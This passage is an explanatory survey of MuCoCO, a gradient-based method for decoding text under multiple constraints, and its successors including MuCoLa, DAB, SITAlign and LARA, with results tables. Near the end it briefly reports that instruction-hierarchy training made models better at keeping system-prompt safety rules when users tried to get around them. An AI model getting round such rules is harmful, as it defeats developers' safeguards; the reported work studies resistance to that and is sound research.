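Kumar and colleagues said the outputs had too many formal words because the classifiers were poorly calibrated, and that the similarity models do not always detect the content lost in the process.

### Speed and memory

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, MuCoCO took about 90 minutes to decode around 1,200 sentences on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. FUDGE took about 20 minutes with one constraint, and beam search took 2 to 5 minutes.

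The true gap may be larger. Ninety minutes for 1,200 sentences is 4.5 seconds per sentence. With eleven lengths per sentence and 100 steps per length, each step would take about 4 milliseconds, during which several neural networks have to process the text and compute gradients. This seems too fast for such a card, so the ninety minutes may cover only one length per sentence. If so, running the full procedure one length at a time would take many hours.

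The search also needs a lot of memory because it adjusts many probabilities at once. Kumar and colleagues processed one sentence at a time. They expected larger batches and lower-precision arithmetic to speed up the search, but lacked the hardware to test larger batches. They also proposed optimizing the tokens' embeddings instead of their probabilities, which would save memory and remove the need for a shared vocabulary. Another way to save time and memory was to use MuCoCO only to create training examples for rare combinations of attributes, and then train an ordinary, faster model on them.

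Kumar and colleagues also warned that people could use the same methods to generate misinformation, spread biases and target individuals to influence public opinion.

### A test on open-ended writing

In 2022, Gu and colleagues tested MuCoCO on a task that the 2021 paper had not covered. Each method had to continue 35 short openings, such as "The potato" or "In summary", with a required sentiment (positive or negative), one of four news topics, and no toxic language. Each method wrote five continuations of every opening for each of the eight combinations of sentiment and topic, or 1,400 texts in total. MuCoCO steered a GPT-2 of the same size as in the style experiments, using classifiers that Gu and colleagues trained on film reviews, news articles and online comments. They scored the results with other classifiers and measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2.

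| Method | Right sentiment | Right topic | Non-toxic | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 64.7% | 63.5% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 62.6 |
| GeDi | 76.1% | 73.8% | 94.2% | 81.4% | 116.6 |
| MuCoCO | 65.0% | 67.2% | 89.5% | 73.9% | 405.6 |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 87.4% | 28.4 |

MuCoCO controlled the attributes slightly better than PPLM and clearly worse than GeDi, and its perplexity was more than three times GeDi's. Perplexity is not always a reliable measure of fluency. In the same study, human raters found GeDi's text more fluent than that of a method with a lower perplexity, 31.9. They did not rate MuCoCO, but judging by its samples, its text was almost certainly not fluent. One continuation, meant to be positive and about business, included the words "the outstanding Russian Returns in the hacking of capitalists".

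The sentiment average also hides a large imbalance. MuCoCO scored 96.2% when the text had to be negative and 33.8% when it had to be positive, while GeDi scored 91.1% and 61.0%. MuCoCO's text therefore tended to count as negative whichever sentiment the user requested.

MuCoCO's detoxification score of 89.5% is weak evidence that it can prevent toxic language. Gu and colleagues did not choose openings that provoke toxic text, and they gave no score for GPT-2 without steering, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Garbled text can also score well. When they removed one part of their own method's training, the method could hardly produce complete texts and its perplexity rose to 473.0, yet its non-toxicity score of 96.0% was the highest in the study. That version scored 95.4% on negative sentiment and 5.6% on positive, so garbling may also account for some of MuCoCO's imbalance between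 the two.

Gu and colleagues blamed the high perplexity on MuCoCO not generating text from left to right, which they considered unsuitable for "generating from scratch". *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) repeated the test with one attribute at a time, and MuCoCO's perplexity was still 381.7, so having to satisfy three attributes at once was not the main cause. MuCoCO's scores rose to 75.4% for sentiment, 73.5% for topic and 94.8% for non-toxicity, while GeDi reached 82.3%, 83.2% and 94.9% with a perplexity of 81.6.

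Kumar and colleagues had designed their MuCoCO experiments around rewriting and translation, where the source determines most of the content. The model therefore gives high probability to a fairly small set of outputs, and greedy decoding provides a sensible estimate of the length. By contrast, thousands of very different continuations are plausible after an opening such as "The potato", and a search that starts with every token equally probable has little to guide it. The settings may also have hurt MuCoCO's results. Gu and colleagues described retraining its classifiers but did not mention adjusting its thresholds or step sizes, whereas they tuned their own method's weights by hand for each combination of attributes.

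The defense has limits, because Kumar and colleagues presented MuCoCO as a general way to control language models. Their first example use was making a dialogue model's replies polite, and a message constrains its reply far less than a French sentence constrains its translation.

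## What later work kept and changed, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues presented MuCoLa, a successor to MuCoCO. It keeps the thresholds and the damped multipliers but represents text more compactly, and it draws varied samples instead of looking for a single best output.

### MuCoLa

MuCoLa stores one embedding at each position, whereas MuCoCO stores a soft token, which is a vector the size of the vocabulary. An embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so a 20-token text takes 25,600 numbers instead of about a million. Kumar and colleagues could fit texts of up to 500 tokens into memory using embeddings, even with constraints, but the largest graphics card they tried ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens when they used soft tokens.

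Embeddings did not remove the need for a shared vocabulary, although the 2021 paper had suggested they would. Every classifier must still use the language model's embedding table, so Kumar and colleagues trained theirs with the embeddings of GPT-2 Large.

The other change concerns variety. MuCoCO's search is deterministic, which is a drawback for a user who wants 25 different continuations of one prompt. MuCoLa treats the Lagrangian as an energy function, a single score that is lower for better texts, and tries to draw each text with a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$. It does this with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step of gradient descent:

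$$e^{t} = \text{Proj}\Big(e^{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{E}(e^{t-1}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\; z^{t}\Big)$$

Here $e^t$ are the embeddings of the whole text at step $t$, $\mathcal{E}$ is the energy, $\eta$ is the step size, $z^t$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. "Proj" replaces each vector with the nearest embedding of an actual token, which keeps the search from producing garbled text. The search starts from random tokens and runs for up to 250 steps. The noise gradually decreases, so the search explores widely at first and settles later.

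Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa on the detoxification task that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts, with the same 10,000 prompts. They constrained a classifier's probability of toxicity to be below 0.01.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| FUDGE | 0.371 | 0.437 | 13.0 |
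| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 |
| MuCoLa | 0.088 | 0.308 | 29.9 |

MuCoLa produced toxic text for fewer prompts than DExperts, but the most toxic continuation for each prompt had the same toxicity on average for both. Human raters found the two equally fluent and non-toxic, and found MuCoLa's text more relevant to the prompt. The perplexity gap between them depends on the version of DExperts, since Liu and colleagues had measured a perplexity of 32.4 for the large version.

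When MuCoLa used two sentiment constraints to generate positive 20-token continuations, a classifier rated 96.0% of them positive, compared with 95.4% for DExperts. MuCoLa's perplexity was about half that of DExperts (28.9 against 55.4), but fewer of its texts were grammatical (77% against 82%) and it repeated more phrases. At 50 tokens, many of its texts ended in loops. Kumar and colleagues had expected this, because language models assign high probability to repetition and MuCoLa searches for high-probability text.

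Even so, these are open-ended tasks, on which Gu and colleagues had measured perplexities of around 400 for MuCoCO. The tests used different prompts and classifiers, but a difference this large suggests that the new search worked much better for generating text from scratch.

MuCoLa can also require particular words. It measures how close the nearest embedding in the text is to the wanted word's embedding, with a threshold strict enough that meeting it guarantees the word is there. In a test that required sentences containing four or five given words, 99.7% of MuCoLa's outputs contained all of them. The figure was 94.5% for COLD, a method from the same year that applies Langevin dynamics to soft tokens with fixed weights. It was 91.0% for a specialized form of beam search, but human raters found that method's sentences more fluent than MuCoLa's.

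Decoding took 15 to 20 times as long as with left-to-right methods, and the user still had to fix the output length in advance. Thresholds also did not help when constraints were incompatible. The failure rate was about 90% when sentiment and keyword constraints conflicted.

### Do the samples come from the right distribution?

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) showed that MuCoLa does not sample from the language model's distribution, however long the search runs. Kumar and colleagues had argued that it should, because the energy is just $-\log P$ once a text meets every constraint and the multipliers have fallen to zero.

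This is because MuCoLa uses only the slope of the energy at the embeddings of actual tokens. If the energy of one text rose while the slopes at all texts stayed the same, that text should appear less often, but MuCoLa would take the same steps as before. COLD has a different flaw. It samples from a distribution over all possible input vectors, most of which correspond to no text, and that distribution may bear little relation to the one over texts.

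Du and colleagues confirmed this on a toy model with a two-word vocabulary, where they could compute the target exactly. MuCoLa came close to the target with some step sizes but never matched it. On GPT-2, MuCoLa's energy fell at first, then levelled off at a value different from the average for ordinary samples.

Their repair uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to correct a sampler. At each step the program proposes a new text $x'$ in place of the current text $x$ and computes

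$$R = \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)} \times \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the target distribution and $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The program accepts the proposal with probability $R$, or always if $R$ is 1 or more. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps the current text for another step. The rule needs only the ratio of two target probabilities, so nobody has to add up the probabilities of all possible texts.

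MuCoLa cannot simply adopt this rule. Its proposal probability is an integral over all the noise values that lead to the same tokens, which is infeasible to compute. Du and colleagues therefore dropped the projection and gave every candidate a proposal probability directly:

$$q(x' \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla U(x)^{\top}(x' - x) - \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert x' - x\rVert_p^p\Big)$$

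$x$ and $x'$ are the texts' embeddings, $U$ is the energy and $\alpha$ is the step size. The first term makes tokens more likely if they should lower the energy according to the gradient. The second makes distant tokens less likely, because the gradient predicts their effect on the energy poorly. Once a sentence has formed, a second sampler replaces the first and changes one token at a time.

Du and colleagues tested the samplers by having a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews write about seven kinds of food. The combined sampler produced the requested food in 99% of texts, with a perplexity of 5.2, almost the same as the model's 5.1 without steering. MuCoLa succeeded in 58% of texts, with a perplexity of 33.1, and FUDGE in 30%, with a perplexity of 5.6. The test was small, at 140 short texts per method, and the model wrote about little besides food.

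Du and colleagues ran MuCoLa without the threshold and changing multiplier it took from MuCoCO. They gave the classifier a fixed weight instead, and their own samplers use fixed weights too. Metropolis–Hastings requires a fixed target, and changing a multiplier during the search changes the target.

Fixed weights are less of a problem in sampling than in optimization. In the earlier example of three translations, A and C scored 5 and B, the compromise, scored 6, so a search for the lowest score could never return B. A correct sampler would return B about 16% of the time, but the user still has to find suitable weights.

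### Searching over actual tokens

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, argued that search in a continuous space explores too little because small movements between tokens change too few words at a time. Their method, DAB, uses gradients but moves only from one actual token to another.

DAB first writes a response from left to right as usual. It then uses the gradient of the constraint to sample a replacement token for every position, without regard to fluency. The result is a guide, which may be nonsense but points towards the constraint. Next, the model writes the response again from left to right, choosing at each position $i$ the token $j$ with the highest value of

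$$\tilde{y}_{i,j} - w_i\, r_i\, \lVert M_j - M_{b_i}\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde{y}_{i,j}$ is the model's ordinary score for the token, and the last factor is the squared distance between the token's embedding and that of the guide token $b_i$. The factor $r_i$ puts the score and the distance on the same scale, and $w_i$ sets the strength of the control. After several rounds, DAB returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

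Pynadath and Zhang compared DAB with MuCoLa and with BOLT, a 2023 method that also generates text from left to right but adjusts the scores with continuous vectors.

| Measure | MuCoLa | BOLT | DAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: average probability of being positive | 0.843 | 0.747 | 0.894 |
| Sentiment: perplexity | 34.8 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| Toxicity: text predicted to be toxic | 7.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
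| Toxicity: perplexity | 58.0 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| Keywords: texts containing the keyword | 100% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Keywords: perplexity | 475.3 | 32.0 | 23.4 |

DAB controlled sentiment and toxicity better than MuCoLa and was far more fluent on all three tasks. But the table only partly supports the explanation, because BOLT also works in a continuous space and its perplexity is close to DAB's. Most of the gain in fluency over MuCoLa seems to come from generating text from left to right again, as Gu and colleagues' criticism of MuCoCO would suggest. Discrete search has clearer advantages in sentiment control and speed: DAB generates 23 tokens per second and BOLT generates 9.

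Pynadath and Zhang did not test DAB with several constraints at once, though handling them was MuCoCO's main purpose. DAB also has no thresholds, so the user must again choose a weight.

### Thresholds in inference-time alignment

Inference-time alignment means steering a frozen model towards helpful or safe responses while it generates them. The two papers below also use the idea of pursuing one goal and setting limits on the others, apparently without influence from MuCoCO, which they do not cite.

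*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) drew on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often look for options that are good enough instead of the best. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses harmless once their score from a harmlessness model reached −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, so raising the score further would gain little.

The resulting method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and keeps the others above thresholds. At each step, it takes 10 candidate tokens and estimates the rewards the finished response would earn if it continued with each one. It then computes a multiplier for each threshold and uses the multipliers to reweight the candidates. It computes them with an approximate formula because searching for the exact values would take too long. As in MuCoCO, the multipliers adapt to each response, but unlike MuCoCO, SITAlign generates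 tokens from left to right and never revises them.

On a safety dataset, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with a baseline's. It rated SITAlign's responses at least as helpful as the baseline's 22.3% more often than those of a method that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards. SITAlign met its harmlessness threshold, but the weighted method scored higher on harmlessness, so the result shows a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness more than a better method overall. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports no comparison with fine-tuning.

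Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, did make that comparison. Their method, LARA, starts from Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. LARA leaves the model frozen and scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

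where $r$ is a helpfulness score, $c$ is a harm score and $\lambda$ is a single multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues calibrate $\lambda$ once, on sample responses to a small set of prompts. Expected harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple binary search finds the right value. In the version that worked best, called Best-of-N, the model then writes several complete responses to each new prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score.

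LARA fixes its multiplier in advance, the textbook approach that Kumar and colleagues had rejected in 2021. The approach is sound here because LARA's underlying problem, choosing a probability distribution over responses instead of a single text, is convex. However, the guarantee is weaker because the limit applies only to the average loss. In the example of the three translations, A had an informality loss of 9 and C a loss of 1. A system that returned A three times out of four and C otherwise would average 7, so it would meet an average limit of 7 even though most of its outputs would exceed it. MuCoCO applies its limit and adjusts its multiplier for each output separately.

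Ranking complete responses also removes MuCoCO's requirements that scoring models be differentiable and share the language model's vocabulary, because these models only score finished text. But ranking can only choose from the responses the language model generates, so it fails if none is acceptable.

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two 3-billion-parameter models. On the Llama model, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, both in the ratings from specialized scoring models and in those from GPT-4o-mini. The scoring models rated best-of-N with LARA more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler fine-tuning method, and competitive with it on harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equal.

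However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed when Chittepu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero or well above the calibrated value. They attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models). The calibration may also have less effect on a general reader's ratings than on the scoring models' scores.

### Prompting and fine-tuning today

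MuCoCO's experiments used models that continued or translated text but did not follow written instructions. With current chat models, the obvious way to get a formal answer is to ask for one. The 2026 survey *From Instruction to Output* describes prompting as less resource-intensive and more adaptable than fine-tuning, and broader in scope than control during decoding. Prompting also works through an API, whereas gradient search needs the model's weights.

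*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept in their answers. The methods included prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations much as PPLM did. Some results for the smaller model follow, with each quality scored from 0 to 2 and compared with the unsteered model.

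| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR (activation steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The other methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but their answers strayed further from the question. On a broader set of side effects, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage. The results for full fine-tuning are less certain because they cover 13 concepts instead of 50. Yang and colleagues did not test gradient search over text, so their results do not show where MuCoCO or MuCoLa would rank.

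Prompting also does well on specific targets. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets ranging from a general attitude, such as enthusiasm, to a specific word, such as "hooray". On a scale from 0 to 4, prompting a Gemma 2 model scored about 3 at every level of detail. The best activation steering method scored 2.94 on the general targets but only 1.72 on the specific ones.

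But a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep working on control during decoding. It groups MuCoLa with other sampling methods and describes newer ones as more effective, particularly sequential Monte Carlo, which develops a set of candidate texts in parallel.

Results from papers that introduce a new method also need caution. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) retested 12 systems with the same data, several classifiers per property and the same output processing. Most did worse than their developers had reported. The 12 included PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and BOLT, but not MuCoCO or MuCoLa.

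Kumar's work moved towards training. His list of *Publications* includes two papers, from 2023 and 2024, on diffusion language models, which are trained to turn noise into text over many steps. The first model, SSD-LM, works with probability distributions over the vocabulary, much like MuCoCO's soft tokens, and the paper's title includes the phrase "modular control".

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, with Kumar as senior author, used reinforcement learning to train models to obey the developer's system prompt when a user's request contradicts it. Half of the 7,192 training examples contained such a conflict. Simple programs checked the answers, for instance by testing whether they were entirely in lowercase. Reinforcement learning needs only the results of these checks, but MuCoCO could not have used the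 checks directly because they are not differentiable.

A developer can steer the trained model by editing the system prompt. On a test of conflicting instructions, training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters to 63%, compared with 46% for the best prompt. The training contained no safety examples, but it also made the models better at following safety rules in the system prompt when users tried to get around them. For a newer model with 35 billion parameters, a prompt explaining which instructions take priority raised the score from 71% to 91%, and training added less than two points.
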